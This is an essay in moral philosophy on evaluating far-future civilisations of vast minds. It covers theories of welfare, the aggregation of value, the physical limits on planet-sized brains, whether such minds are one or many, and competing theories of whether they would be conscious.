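# Judging far-future worlds of minds vastly greater than human ones

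## What is being judged and the terms needed

How to evaluate vast future minds is a problem in moral philosophy. Vast minds are those whose physical size, computing power or intelligence exceeds a human's by many orders of magnitude. The problem arises within longtermism, the view that people today have strong moral reasons to shape the very distant future for the better, because acting on that view requires judging which futures are better. Some possible futures are inhabited by beings much like humans, and others by vast minds.

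Would it be a good future if civilisation were a billion years old and its inhabitants had brains the size of planets, thought far faster than people do, and perhaps had feelings no human has had? This case is hypothetical, but futurists have described similar ones. Anders Sandberg, then a research fellow at Oxford, discussed two on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. In one, humanity turns itself into software, runs short of computing power and converts a few planets of the solar system into computing centres. In the other, civilisation outlasts the stars and lives off the energy of matter falling into black holes until protons decay, which he puts beyond 10^36 years. He expects that most of the beings alive in that period would be "utterly dissimilar to us".

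Someone judging a foreign city can assume, without noticing, that its residents need food and sleep, mostly dislike pain, and want their children to live. None of these assumptions is safe for a planet-sized brain, which may have no body to hurt and no children. Visible achievements are also very little evidence of whether such a world is good. A civilisation could move stars and contain no conscious experience, or contain a great deal of it, all dreadful. Calling the civilisation old and clever doesn't explain what is good about it.

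### Where the question came from

*Star Maker* (1937), by the British writer Olaf Stapledon, contains an early statement of the problem. Its human narrator travels through the galaxy and finds worlds whose members have joined by telepathy into one conscious individual. The members die, but the world-mind lives on and makes plans that cover many millions of years. A few of these worlds go mad, or seem to, and set out to spread their own kind of community across the galaxy, by war if necessary. Their opponents think them insane or wicked, but they consider themselves "superbly sane, practical, and virtuous" and conclude with regret that their opponents are blind to the highest values.

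The narrator and his companions get to know the mad worlds intimately and often cannot tell which side is sane. They start out biased towards the invaders, because they prize mental development above everything, but end up siding with the backward natives. The narrator also admits that he has only the words for ordinary human craziness and vice to describe the perversion of faculties no human has. This is fiction, so it is no evidence about real minds, but it is a useful case because deferring to the more intelligent party would not settle the question. Two vast minds, each far above the observer, condemn each other, and at least one of them is wrong, unless there is nothing to be right about.

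In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind is a human-like mind that runs faster, while a "strongly" superhuman mind differs in kind. Vinge illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows, to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the task. He wrote that an era with such minds in it is "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil".

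Vinge's line is about the era, but it is easy to read more into it. *The Disconnection Thesis*, by the philosopher David Roden (2013), applies it to posthuman beings themselves, who might be so alien that humans could neither evaluate them nor responsibly ignore them. Vinge's own reason is that the classical frame assumes isolated, unchanging minds with thin, slow links between them. Blame and promises do seem to depend on knowing where one person stops and the next begins. But Vinge thought that some notions of ethics would still apply. He mentions a rule he attributes to the mathematician I. J. Good (treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you), and he suggests that bandwidth might one day mark the boundary between self and other. His argument gives a reason to doubt that anyone could count the sufferers, but no reason to think that agony in such a mind would be neither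 good nor bad.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, moved the discussion from the strangeness of such beings to their value. In *Transhumanist Values* (2003), he argued that human life covers a tiny part of the possible ways of living, and that some of the others may be extremely valuable. Later work has focused on digital minds, which run on computers and remain largely hypothetical. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that many moral intuitions and practices rest on assumptions about human nature that need not hold for such minds.

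Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked experts to forecast, for ten years after the first digital mind, what share of all digital welfare would belong to minds with over a thousand times a typical human's capacity for welfare. Many respondents doubted that anyone could build such minds so soon, and the survey also records the worry that there would be little commercial reason to build them, but neither consideration has much force over a billion years.

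### Posthumans, consciousness and moral status

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. He lists three such capacities: healthspan (staying healthy, active and productive), cognition (which includes appreciating music and jokes as well as memory and reasoning), and emotion (enjoying life and responding fittingly to events and other people). The term therefore covers both a planet-sized brain and a woman who stays fit to the age of four hundred but is otherwise ordinary.

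That breadth matters when reading the arguments. Bostrom makes the posthuman prospect attractive with a story in which the reader improves by stages, first within the human range and then beyond it, up to a 170th birthday with new art forms, new games and music that is to Mozart as Mozart is to bad Muzak. The story is persuasive, but it describes someone who is still recognisably a person, with friends and hobbies. Bostrom himself says that imagination fails further on and that we see only "the nearer shores", and the planet-sized brain is far beyond those.

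A mode of being is a set of capacities and other general conditions of life. The human mode includes a lifespan of about eighty years, a few senses and a need for company. People can live well or badly within any one mode, so Bostrom treats a mode's value as the amount of value that lives of that sort tend to contain across a wide range of plausible circumstances. Money is valuable in the same loose sense, even though a thief may murder someone for it. We can judge this tendency for human life from a long record, but there is no such record for a mode of being that nobody has lived.

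Roden calls Bostrom's definition one of the most widely used but objects that it includes improvement as a condition. Some descendants of humanity might lose central capacities while gaining others for which humans have no concept. His example is the Borg of *Star Trek*, a collective that becomes powerful by suppressing reflection and agency in each of its members. He also cites the philosopher Allen Buchanan's observation that enhancing a capacity makes it work more effectively but need not make its owner's life better. An evaluator who claims that a bigger memory or a faster mind makes a life better therefore needs to argue for it.

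Consciousness means subjective experience. A creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, as is presumably true of a bat but not of a brick. Moral status means how much a being's interests count in their own right, as distinct from how strong those interests are. When a doctor treats a broken leg before a sprained wrist, the patient with the broken leg has a stronger interest in being treated, but both patients have the same moral status.

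*Artificial Persons* (2026) disputes the common assumption that only conscious beings can have moral status, and lists others who doubt it. Ladak, for instance, concluded in 2024 that artificial systems with sufficiently complex preferences and goals may have moral standing even if they aren't conscious, and Gunkel rejects the idea that moral status rests on any particular property. These are minority positions in the public debate, but they are reason enough to treat consciousness and moral status as separate questions until someone has argued from one to the other.

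### What makes a life go well

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The entry *Well-Being* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as what is ultimately good for a person, which excludes things like money that are good only for what they bring. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three types, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes Parfit's definitions and argues for a larger taxonomy, but his three types are enough to show where the difficulty in judging far-future worlds arises.

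On hedonistic theories, the best thing for someone is whatever would make their life happiest. On these theories, a man whose friends secretly despise him loses nothing if he enjoys their company all his life and never finds out.

On desire-fulfilment theories, what is best for someone is whatever would best fulfil their desires over their whole life. Suppose a composer badly wants an orchestra to play her symphony, and one in a distant city does, but she never finds out. On these theories, her life has gone better, although she feels no different.

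According to objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. If friendship is on the list, a contented hermit who has never wanted a friend is still missing something good.

The three theories mostly agree in ordinary human cases because people tend to want and enjoy pleasure and friendship, so one can usually judge a city without choosing a theory. They may not agree about a planet-sized brain. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) allows for digital minds with strong desires and few or no conscious experiences. A hedonist must say that a mind with no experiences has no welfare, while a desire theorist could say that it has an enormous amount. List theorists have a different difficulty, because humans drew up the list by looking at human lives.

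### Adding lives up

A verdict on one life is not yet a verdict on a world. The simplest way to get from one to the other is to add. The total value of a world, on this approach, is the sum of the welfare of everyone in it, with bad lives entering as negative numbers:

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

When longtermists call the far future astronomically valuable, they usually have in mind a future with an astronomically large number of individuals. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) makes this explicit and mentions in passing the alternative, a far future with "just a single galaxy-spanning individual".

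Suppose, hypothetically, that future A contains 10^16 (ten million billion) separate human-like minds, while future B contains one mind running on the same amount of hardware. That amount is 10^16 brain-equivalents, where a brain-equivalent is the computation that one human brain performs. If each life in A has positive welfare w, then A's total is 10^16 × w, and B's total is higher only if its single mind has more welfare than that. Equal hardware does not settle which total is higher, because nobody has shown that a single mind's welfare grows in proportion to its hardware.

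Since nobody knows the welfare of the mind in Future B, an evaluator has to work with guesses. The expected value of an option is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up:

EV = p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + … + pₖVₖ

Suppose someone thinks it 99% likely that the mind in B feels nothing and has zero welfare, and 1% likely that its welfare is 10^18 × w. The expected value of B is then 0.01 × 10^18 × w, or 10^16 × w, the same as A. These numbers are made up, but the pattern is real. All of B's expected value comes from a 1% guess about an enormous quantity, so the source of that guess matters a great deal.

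### Good for whom

"Would that future be good?" can mean at least three things, and people who answer different ones may think that they disagree.

The judgment can be about welfare, meaning whether such a life is good for the one who lives it. Bostrom addresses this question when he argues that some posthuman lives would be very worthwhile. He distinguishes welfare from moral status. A person who dies at fifteen after years of poverty and isolation has had a worse life than someone who reaches eighty with friends and achievements, but does not have a lower moral status.

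The question can also be whether such a life makes the world better. That depends partly on how the life affects others. Diversity, equality and fairness may matter too, unless one accepts welfarism, the view that welfare is the only value. There is also an old dispute about whether adding happy beings improves a world at all. According to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, if adding happy people is good, then creating minds with immense welfare is probably good as well; if it is not, the answer depends on whether those who already exist would benefit. So one can accept that the mind in Future B is in bliss and still deny that its existence makes the world better.

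Judging such a world can also mean asking whether it is good for us. Bostrom points out that some modes of being may be possible, but not for us, because anything that lived that way would be too different to be the same person. He compares this to the old doubt about whether a purified soul in heaven could still be the person who died. He also imagines someone instantly and painlessly killing the six billion people alive when he wrote and replacing them with six billion similar ones. Total value would hardly change, yet he thinks one should strongly resist the swap. But he accepts that people might favour posthuman successors because the successors' lives would be more worthwhile, a reason that does not require any present person to become one of them. For a civilisation a billion years off, that reason is probably more relevant than whether the change is good for us.

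To judge the planet-sized brains, an evaluator first has to describe them (how large they are, how fast they run, whether there is one or many), because nobody can add up welfare without knowing whose welfare to add. The next questions are whether the minds are conscious and, after that, how much welfare, good or bad, a single one could have. Those estimates rely on theories that humans made for human lives, so the evaluator then has to ask whether the theories leave out some kinds of value, and whether to judge by present human standards, the vast minds' own, or those that someone would hold if fully informed and thinking clearly. It then helps to find out how much of such a mind's experience could be conveyed to a human at all, and to correct for the mistakes people make when they imagine the rest. Finally, the evaluator has to combine the estimates and, because some of them will stay very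 uncertain, decide how to act in the meantime.

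## Describing the minds: size, speed and unity

A human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, uses about 20 watts and sends signals at a few hundred metres a second at most. None of these numbers is close to a physical limit. Light travels about a million times faster than a nerve signal, and transistors switch in about a billionth of a second, while a neuron needs about a thousandth. With a planet's worth of material, one could in principle build something both bigger and faster than a brain. But the larger a mind is, the harder it is to make it fast. This trade-off affects how many minds a planet-sized brain contains, and so how many lives an evaluator has to add up.

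### Energy, heat and matter

Futurists on a mailing list in the early 1990s called planet-sized computers "Jupiter brains". *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) works out what such computers could do under known physics. Ordinary molecular matter can switch up to about 10^15 times a second before the energy involved starts to break chemical bonds. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd calculates that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer using all of its energy could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion, and Lloyd thinks it is unlikely that anyone could build it. A kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could still perform about 10^40 operations a second, so raw computing speed probably wouldn't hold a vast mind back.

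Heat is a more serious obstacle. Erasing one bit of information releases at least this much energy as heat:

E = k_B × T × ln 2

Here T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. This is Landauer's principle, and at room temperature the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased. The brain uses far more. If all 10^11 neurons fired a hundred times a second, about their maximum rate, each firing would use enough energy to erase almost 700 million bits at this minimum. A firing does more than erase one bit, since it affects thousands of other neurons, but the brain's work could probably be done with much less energy.

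Erasing a bit uses energy, which a computer can in principle avoid by never erasing anything. In practice, it has to correct errors, which means erasing faulty bits, and take in information from a disorderly outside world. Sandberg notes that a planet-sized civilisation of software might choose to ignore the outside world completely.

Whatever heat remains has to escape. A ball of computing material produces heat throughout its volume but radiates it only from its surface, so a bigger ball runs hotter. Setting heat produced equal to heat radiated gives the largest possible radius:

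R = 3σT⁴ / P

P is the heat produced per cubic metre, T is the highest temperature the material can stand, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a later post on Sandberg's blog, puts numbers into the formula. Living brain tissue produces about 14,000 watts per cubic metre. A solid ball that produced heat at that rate would reach 3,600 K, where molecular matter melts, at a radius of only 2 kilometres. (At body temperature the formula gives about 11 centimetres, which is roughly the size of a human head.)

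One way round this is to compute slowly. For quantum-dot logic, a proposed kind of very small circuit, the post gives a maximum radius of 470 metres at full speed. At 3% of full speed, each cubic metre produces a thousandth of the heat, and the maximum radius rises to 470 kilometres. The larger, slower processor does about thirty million times as much computing in total, because it has a billion times the volume. Pumping coolant out to large radiators also helps, although the pipes take up room and lengthen the path signals must travel. The post concludes that "processors by their nature tend to be hot and small", and that a planet-sized system would either rely on reversible computing or be mostly passive storage. Because a planet-sized brain might be mostly storage, an evaluator can't infer from its mass how much thinking it does.

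Sandberg finds no physical limit on the size of a well-balanced structure, though gravity constrains how it can be built. He calculates that a solid diamond ball would collapse at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres, somewhat larger than Earth's. A Jupiter-sized brain would have to be much less dense, or use rotation or electromagnetic forces to hold itself up.

Growth in computing power is also limited. *Moore's law* is the observation that computing power doubles every couple of years. *Universal Limits on Computation* calculates, from the energy available in an expanding universe, that no civilisation could sustain this rate for more than 600 years. A civilisation a billion years old must have spent nearly all of its history growing more slowly than that, so its age is a poor guide to the size of its minds.

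### Size against speed

No signal travels faster than light, which takes about 43 milliseconds to cross an Earth-sized mind and 0.47 seconds to cross a Jupiter-sized one. The faster a mind thinks, the more subjective time it experiences during these delays.

| Size of the mind | One crossing at light speed | Subjective delay at 1,000 times human speed | Subjective delay at 1,000,000 times human speed |
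|---|---|---|---|
| A building 30 metres across | 0.1 microseconds | 0.1 milliseconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Earth | 43 milliseconds | 43 seconds | 12 hours |
| Jupiter | 0.47 seconds | 8 minutes | 5 days |
| A swarm around the Sun at Earth's distance | 17 minutes | 12 days | 32 years |

The crossing times in the table are for a message that travels the full diameter. Two points picked at random inside a ball are on average about half a diameter apart, so a typical message takes about half as long.

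A human mind acts as a whole on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds. Sandberg infers that a human-like mind running at normal speed could extend over at most 30,000 kilometres before light delay forced it to slow down. An Earth-sized mind fits within that limit, but a Jupiter-sized mind would have to think at about a fifth of human speed to stay as well coordinated as a person. For a mind running a million times faster than a human one, the limit would be 30 metres.

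Sandberg expresses the conflict as a ratio:

S = length / (signal speed × time of one processing step)

S is roughly the number of steps a part completes in the time a message takes to reach it from the far side. For a human brain, with a length of 0.1 metres, signals at 100 metres a second and steps of a thousandth of a second, S is about 1. The later post gives a range of 0.1 to 10, depending on which signals and neurons one picks. For "Zeus", Sandberg's example of a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, S is about 4 × 10^10. Even Lloyd's litre-sized computer has an S of about 10^10, because its steps are so short. Its S would fall to around 1 only if it were crushed into a black hole, where every bit would in effect connect with every other in a single step.

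Larger minds also need disproportionately more wiring. If a sphere doubles in radius, it has room for eight times as many processors, but the long links between them also double in length, so they take up sixteen times the space. Sandberg gives each processor in Zeus about a hundred links, only about one of them long-distance. Even so, the wiring fills nearly the whole planet, and the processors form a layer about 1,350 metres thick on top. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) contrasts a human brain, whose parts are close together but short of energy, with a "Dyson Brain" built around a star, which could suffer from long delays and wasteful energy conversion.

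More hardware does not speed up every kind of thought. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) distinguishes tasks that can be split up from tasks in which each step needs the result of the last. A thousand processors can add a thousand numbers in about ten rounds, by adding pairs, then pairs of the results, and so on. They can't speed up calculating the paths of three bodies that orbit one another in the same way, because each position depends on the one before. A mind with 10^16 times the hardware of a human brain might survey a vast number of possibilities at once and still take as long as a person over a long chain of reasoning.

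A very large mind is still possible, because the whole can run slowly while its parts run fast. Sandberg points out that humans already work a little like this. Low-level systems in the brain handle most perception and movement, while the conscious mind runs several hundred milliseconds behind and mistakes their work for its own. He conjectures that a mind with more such levels could be much larger and still experience itself as one. The later post applies the idea to a whole civilisation, which could find the pace of the universe convenient even though the universe seems frozen to its individual members.

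I think the conjecture is plausible for slow systems and much less so for fast ones.

In a human brain, the fast low-level systems are simple, and the visual cortex doesn't form opinions of its own between signals from the frontal lobes. In a Jupiter-sized brain running at a million times human speed, any region the size of a building could hold a complete human-like mind. A signal from the far side would take more than five subjective days to reach that mind, and the answer to a question would take about eleven. The mind could change its plans before the answer arrived, so two such regions are more like people who write to each other than like the two halves of a brain.

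Slowing down to produce less heat does not restore unity either. When the quantum-dot ball drops to 3% of full speed, each region that can stay synchronized grows about thirtyfold in radius. But the radius of the whole ball grows a thousandfold, so it has about thirty thousand times as many separate regions.

### One mind, a society, or something between

Short communication delays are not enough to make one mind. Two people in the same room can communicate with almost no delay, but neither can directly use the other's memories and sensations in reasoning, speaking and deciding. They have to share these through speech, which conveys only a little at a time.

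Split-brain patients are the best-known hard case for this test. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. In experiments, a patient may deny having seen a picture shown only to the right hemisphere, while the left hand picks out the matching object. Access is partly lost, yet in daily life the patient mostly behaves as one person. *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* defends the view that the patient is one person. People ordinarily tell themselves apart from others by knowing one body from the inside and moving it directly. If each hemisphere has its own thinker, neither thinker can tell itself apart from the other this way, because they share a body. They could work out that they are two only by theorising.

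This argument is hard to apply to a planet-sized brain, which might have no body or a million of them. Its regions could easily tell themselves apart if each controlled its own machines and sensed the world through them, but not if they all shared the same sensors and machines. The first case would count in favour of calling the brain a society.

Shared goals are a weaker test of unity, because the members of an orchestra can share a goal without being one person, and one person can want both to smoke and to quit. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, notes that many philosophers accept corporations, courts and states as agents in their own right, but argues tentatively that they are not conscious. If he is right, a system can pursue goals as a unit without being a single subject whose life goes well or badly.

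Carl Shulman describes whole brain emulations as software models that can reliably mimic the behaviour of human brains. If someone made a thousand copies of one emulation, they would begin with the same memories and goals, but none would feel another's pain. They would be a thousand separate minds, and they would diverge over time. The number of experiences is less clear if all thousand receive exactly the same inputs and never diverge. Some philosophers would count a thousand experiences and others only one.

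Merging minds, like dividing them, can make it hard to count experiences. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins joined at the head, have a bridge of tissue between their brains that seems to let sensations pass from one to the other. Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana does not, and their family saw Tatiana try to scrape the taste off her tongue when only Krista was eating it. The twins are clearly two people, but it is uncertain whether they share one experience of the taste or each have their own.

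Perhaps some systems are neither one mind nor several. In *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023) describe an "ancillary mind" based on Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*, in which a starship's mind acts through many human bodies. They place it between a group of individuals who communicate and a single mind spread out in space, and argue that there is no determinate answer to how many persons or subjects it contains. They find no good evidence for the objection that personhood appears all at once at some threshold, and they think it implausible to object that conscious subjects always come in whole numbers. A planet-sized brain could be a similar case, because its parts could be connected to almost any degree, and there is no reason to expect it to be clearly one mind or clearly several.

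If the number of subjects in a mind is indeterminate, it is hard to add up welfare life by life. One response is to count experiences instead of subjects, so that a single pain shared by ten thousand overlapping regions of a vast mind counts once. This seems right when the regions overlap almost completely. A brain minus one neuron could presumably still feel a headache, but nobody thinks a headache is billions of times worse because a brain contains billions of these slightly smaller brains. Counting the pain once seems less right when the overlap is small. If two otherwise separate people shared one nerve and one toothache, both would suffer from it, and that looks like two misfortunes.

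### Futures A and B

The two futures introduced earlier avoid these border cases by stipulation. They are not forecasts. Each has a power budget of 2 × 10^17 watts, about as much as the sunlight that reaches Earth and roughly one two-billionth of the Sun's output. At 20 watts a brain, the budget supports

2 × 10^17 / 20 = 10^16 brain-equivalents.

Future A has more than a million separate minds for every person alive today. They talk to one another as people do. No two are exact copies, and none has direct access to another's experiences. The single mind in Future B has one set of aims, and what any part of it knows is available to the whole.

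A further condition on future B is that the parts of its mind are not persons, just as a patch of someone's cortex is not a person. Evnine (2005), in *Containing Multitudes*, holds that a group person must have the characteristics distinctive of persons and must also consist of persons, or of things relevantly like them. If the mind in B were such a group person, B might contain everyone in A plus one more person, which would spoil the comparison.

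Light delay alone would not stop the mind in B from thinking at human speed as a single mind. Packed side by side, 10^16 human brains would form a ball only about 30 kilometres across, but to radiate 2 × 10^17 watts its surface would have to be at about 5,900 K, slightly hotter than the surface of the Sun. To stay near room temperature, the mind would need a radiating surface almost as large as Earth's. If its hardware were spread over a sphere a little smaller than Earth, a signal would cross it in about 40 milliseconds. A part that acts a hundred times a second would take four steps in that time, and that number is within the range for a human brain. Whether any design could connect so many parts closely enough is unknown, but B assumes that one can.

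Running both futures at human speed is also a choice. If each step took the same energy, the budget could instead run 10^10 minds at a million times human speed, each living a million subjective years per calendar year. The figure of 20 watts is another choice, and probably a cautious one, because the brain uses far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Better hardware would raise the number of brain-equivalents in both A and B, so the comparison would still be between many minds and one on equal hardware. The set-up doesn't specify whether the mind in B feels anything or, if it does, how its welfare would compare with a human's.

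## Deciding whether such minds would be conscious

The single mind in Future B could be extremely intelligent, but that doesn't mean it would feel anything. Intelligence is the ability to do things such as solve problems and reach goals, whereas consciousness is having experiences. Slime moulds, which have no neurons, can find their way through mazes. In an interview with the John Templeton Foundation, the philosopher Susan Schneider welcomes calling this intelligence. She says intelligence and consciousness may turn out to go together, but warns against assuming this from the start.

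The question is hard partly because "consciousness" has two meanings. The philosopher Ned Block distinguished access consciousness, which is having information available for reasoning and planning, from phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience. Conscious Entities, a blog that discusses Schneider's work, argues that a superintelligent being could hardly lack access consciousness, because it has to solve problems and make plans. The mind in B has access consciousness almost by definition, since what any part of it knows is available to the whole. Theories of consciousness differ on whether subjective experience comes with access consciousness.

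People usually judge that others are conscious because others have similar brains and behavior. A planet-sized brain resembles a human too little for this to work well. Asking it whether it is conscious might not help either, because a mind that learned to talk from conscious beings could describe experiences without having any.

### What the main theories imply for Future B

According to functionalism, a state is pain because of its causes and effects. Damage causes it, and it makes the creature wince, avoid the source and want relief. The material doesn't matter, so a computer would be in pain if one of its states played the same role. Functionalists often argue from a case in which surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with devices that send exactly the same signals. The person would behave as before, and it is hard to believe that their experience would fade while they sincerely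 insisted that nothing had changed.

This argument works best for Future A, whose minds are human-like. Even if they run on computers, they could keep the organisation that makes humans conscious. The mind in B doesn't have that organisation, so a functionalist would need to know which functions matter and in how much detail. In *Possible Psychology of a Matrioshka Brain*, Schwitzgebel (2014) works out what a computer built as nested shells around the Sun would need to last. It would have to detect threats such as comets, plan its responses, check itself for damage and errors, and remember what it discovered. It would also need fairly stable priorities and some record of whether things were going well or badly. If rough functions like these are enough for consciousness, the mind in B is probably conscious. If the finer details of human brains matter, functionalism doesn't settle whether it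 is.

Global workspace theory ties consciousness to one function, broadcasting information across the brain. On this theory, many specialised systems work unconsciously and compete to have their results broadcast to all the others, and the results that are broadcast become conscious. You can drive past a tree without noticing it, but if the tree starts to fall, you can use that information to brake, to shout a warning and to remember the event later.

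B seems to pass this test easily, but much depends on what "available" means. Every book in a library is available to every reader, although nobody is reading most of them. If B works like a library, it broadcasts little of what it knows, and most of its contents may be unconscious. If B constantly broadcasts everything to every part of itself, its contents don't compete to be broadcast, and that competition is part of the theory. The theory grew out of studies of humans, who can hold only a few items in mind at once, so it gives little guidance on whether a workspace with a billion items would produce one enormous experience or none.

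Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with integrated information, written Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ measures how much of the parts' effect on one another's states would be lost if the system were cut in two at its weakest point. It depends on the hardware's physical connections, not on the software. In an ordinary computer chip, each transistor takes input from only a few others. Supporters of the theory therefore expect the chip to have very little Φ, even when running a perfect simulation of a human brain. A machine with physical feedback connections like a brain's could have much more.

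The description of B gives an amount of computation but not the wiring, which we would need to apply integrated information theory. Even with the wiring, nobody could calculate Φ by checking every cut. There are 2^(n−1) − 1 ways to cut a system of n parts in two. For only 300 parts, that is about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Tononi adds an exclusion postulate, which holds that when one integrated system lies inside another, only the one with more integrated information is conscious. In Zeus, Sandberg's planet-sized design, nearly all the links between processors are short, so information might be more integrated within each neighbourhood than across the planet. If so, the neighbourhoods would be conscious but the planet as a whole would not. B would then contain an enormous number of tiny minds. The condition that no part of B is a person doesn't rule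 this out, because a small conscious region need not be a person.

The postulate has some strange consequences. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, imagines an election with so many voters and ballot measures that information becomes more integrated across the electorate than within any one voter's brain. Adding a single voter could make all the voters lose consciousness, although they would go on behaving exactly as before.

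Other views tie consciousness to living bodies. The philosopher John Searle held that no arrangement of beer cans, wire and windmills could be conscious, because a conscious system must duplicate the causal powers of a brain. If only living tissue has those powers and the mind in B runs on chips, B contains no experience. The same is true of Future A if its minds also run on chips. When we give each life in A a welfare of w, we assume that its hardware can support experience.

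Supporters of these views need to explain which feature of life matters. Schwitzgebel argues that it can hardly be reproduction, because if people one day lived far longer and stopped having children, they would still be conscious. Self-maintenance is a better candidate. A living body has to keep its temperature and chemistry within narrow limits, and feelings such as hunger and pain may be part of how it does so. But a planet-sized brain that lasts a billion years also has to repair itself and keep itself cool. A view based on self-maintenance might therefore count it as conscious, unless the view requires self-maintenance at every level down to individual cells, as in animals.

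Experiments have started to test some of these theories. In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, published a direct test of global workspace theory and integrated information theory in *Nature*. Supporters of both theories had agreed in advance on what each predicted. The researchers then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images such as faces and objects. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as someone saw an image, but the researchers did not find this lasting synchrony. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity involving the front of the brain both when an image appeared and when it disappeared, but the burst at disappearance was mostly missing.

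These results are a problem for both theories as accounts of human brains, but we can learn little from them about the mind in B, which need not have anything like the front and back of a human brain. Even if the results had clearly supported workspace theory, they would have shown only that broadcasting accompanies consciousness in humans, who also have neurons, living bodies and physical feedback connections. To find out which of these features matter for consciousness, researchers would need to study systems that have some of them and lack others. They would also need a way to tell, without relying on such a system's own reports, whether it was having experiences.

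### Whether a superintelligence would need experience

In UConn Today's *Philosopher Ponders ‘Alien Minds’ for NASA* (2015), Schneider held that AI can be conscious, while admitting that this was controversial. But the next year, in Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien*, she gave several reasons why the most intelligent beings in the universe might feel nothing.

Silicon might be the wrong material for consciousness. Carbon seems more suitable than silicon for complex life, so the chemical difference might affect consciousness too. Schneider suggests that we could find out if doctors one day use silicon chips to replace parts of the brain involved in attention and working memory, because patients may then report that some kind of experience has gone. Such a report would be useful evidence, although it might only mean that the chip worked badly. A report that nothing had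 changed would be harder to interpret, because a chip that sent exactly the right signals to the rest of the brain would produce that report whether or not the patient had lost any experience.

Consciousness might also require deliberate engineering, and engineers might prefer not to build it in. A company that makes robots to clean up nuclear reactors, for example, doesn't want to be accused of slavery. This is a good reason to doubt that the first intelligent machines will be conscious, but a weaker reason to doubt it of minds that have had a billion years to redesign themselves.

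Her argument from efficiency applies more directly to vast minds. Only a small part of human mental processing is conscious, and consciousness tends to accompany new tasks that need attention. A learner driver thinks about every gear change, while an experienced driver on a familiar road can drive mostly by unconscious habit. A superintelligence would be an expert in everything, so it might have nothing new to learn and no need for slow, careful thought. If it kept improving itself, it might get rid of consciousness to save resources. Schneider writes that consciousness "may be a blip" over the history of the universe.

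Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is Most of the Intelligence in the Universe Non-Conscious AI?*, is more hopeful. He replies that there is no limit to how hard problems can get, since mathematics contains arbitrarily difficult ones, and that competing superintelligences would benefit from thinking a little better than their rivals. Neither point is very reassuring about Future B, because the mind there has no rivals and Schwitzgebel concedes that a superintelligence might not care about mathematics. The mind in Future B would still meet problems that take a long time because each step depends on the last, but a long calculation doesn't have to involve consciousness.

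He also argues that a large system has to share information widely if it is to act coherently. Suppose a large AI detects a lot of visible light from one direction. It can tell other AIs about the light and use the information to adjust its long-term plans and its processing of sound. On several leading theories, its representation of the light would be conscious. Without this sort of sharing, one part of the AI wouldn't know what another part was doing. This is a better argument for B, which has to pursue one set of aims across a whole planet.

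An AI designer commenting on Schwitzgebel's post objected that the routines for sharing information are much like those for memory or recognising objects, and saw no reason why they should produce experience. Schwitzgebel answered that sharing information suggests consciousness in a system whose complexity and sophisticated behaviour already make it a serious candidate, but that he hadn't meant it to be sufficient in every system.

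The example of the driver has a further problem. Experienced drivers may stop attending to the road, but they are usually still conscious of something else, such as the radio or an argument they had at breakfast. The efficiency argument works only if a superintelligence has nothing else worth attending to, and Schneider's reasons for thinking that it has mastered every task don't establish that.

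### Large groups as a test case

Materialists think that people are conscious because the matter in them is organised in the right way. Most materialists accept that rabbits are conscious, and they would probably say the same of intelligent aliens with very different bodies. Schwitzgebel argues that they should therefore take seriously the idea that a large group of people can itself be conscious. His example is the United States, which he thinks might have a stream of experience in addition to those of its citizens.

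He reaches this conclusion through two imaginary species. Supersquids have brains spread across a thousand detachable tentacles, which roam the sea and communicate by light signals. Antheads look like woolly mammoths but have ten million insects in their heads and humps instead of neurons. Members of both species can hold a conversation and appreciate art as well as humans can. If they are conscious, a conscious mind can have gaps between its parts, and those parts can be animals. And if rabbits are conscious, a mind doesn't need to be clever to be conscious.

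Schwitzgebel then argues that the United States has the features that materialists usually think make brains special. It pursues goals, responds to threats and monitors itself, for example by holding a census. Its members also exchange a huge amount of information. About 3 × 10^8 people live there, and a human eye has about 10^8 light-detecting cells. If one three-hundredth of the stimulation of those cells counts as information from other people, the number of connections is

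3 × 10^8 × 10^8 / 300 = 10^14,

which is about the number of connections in a human brain.

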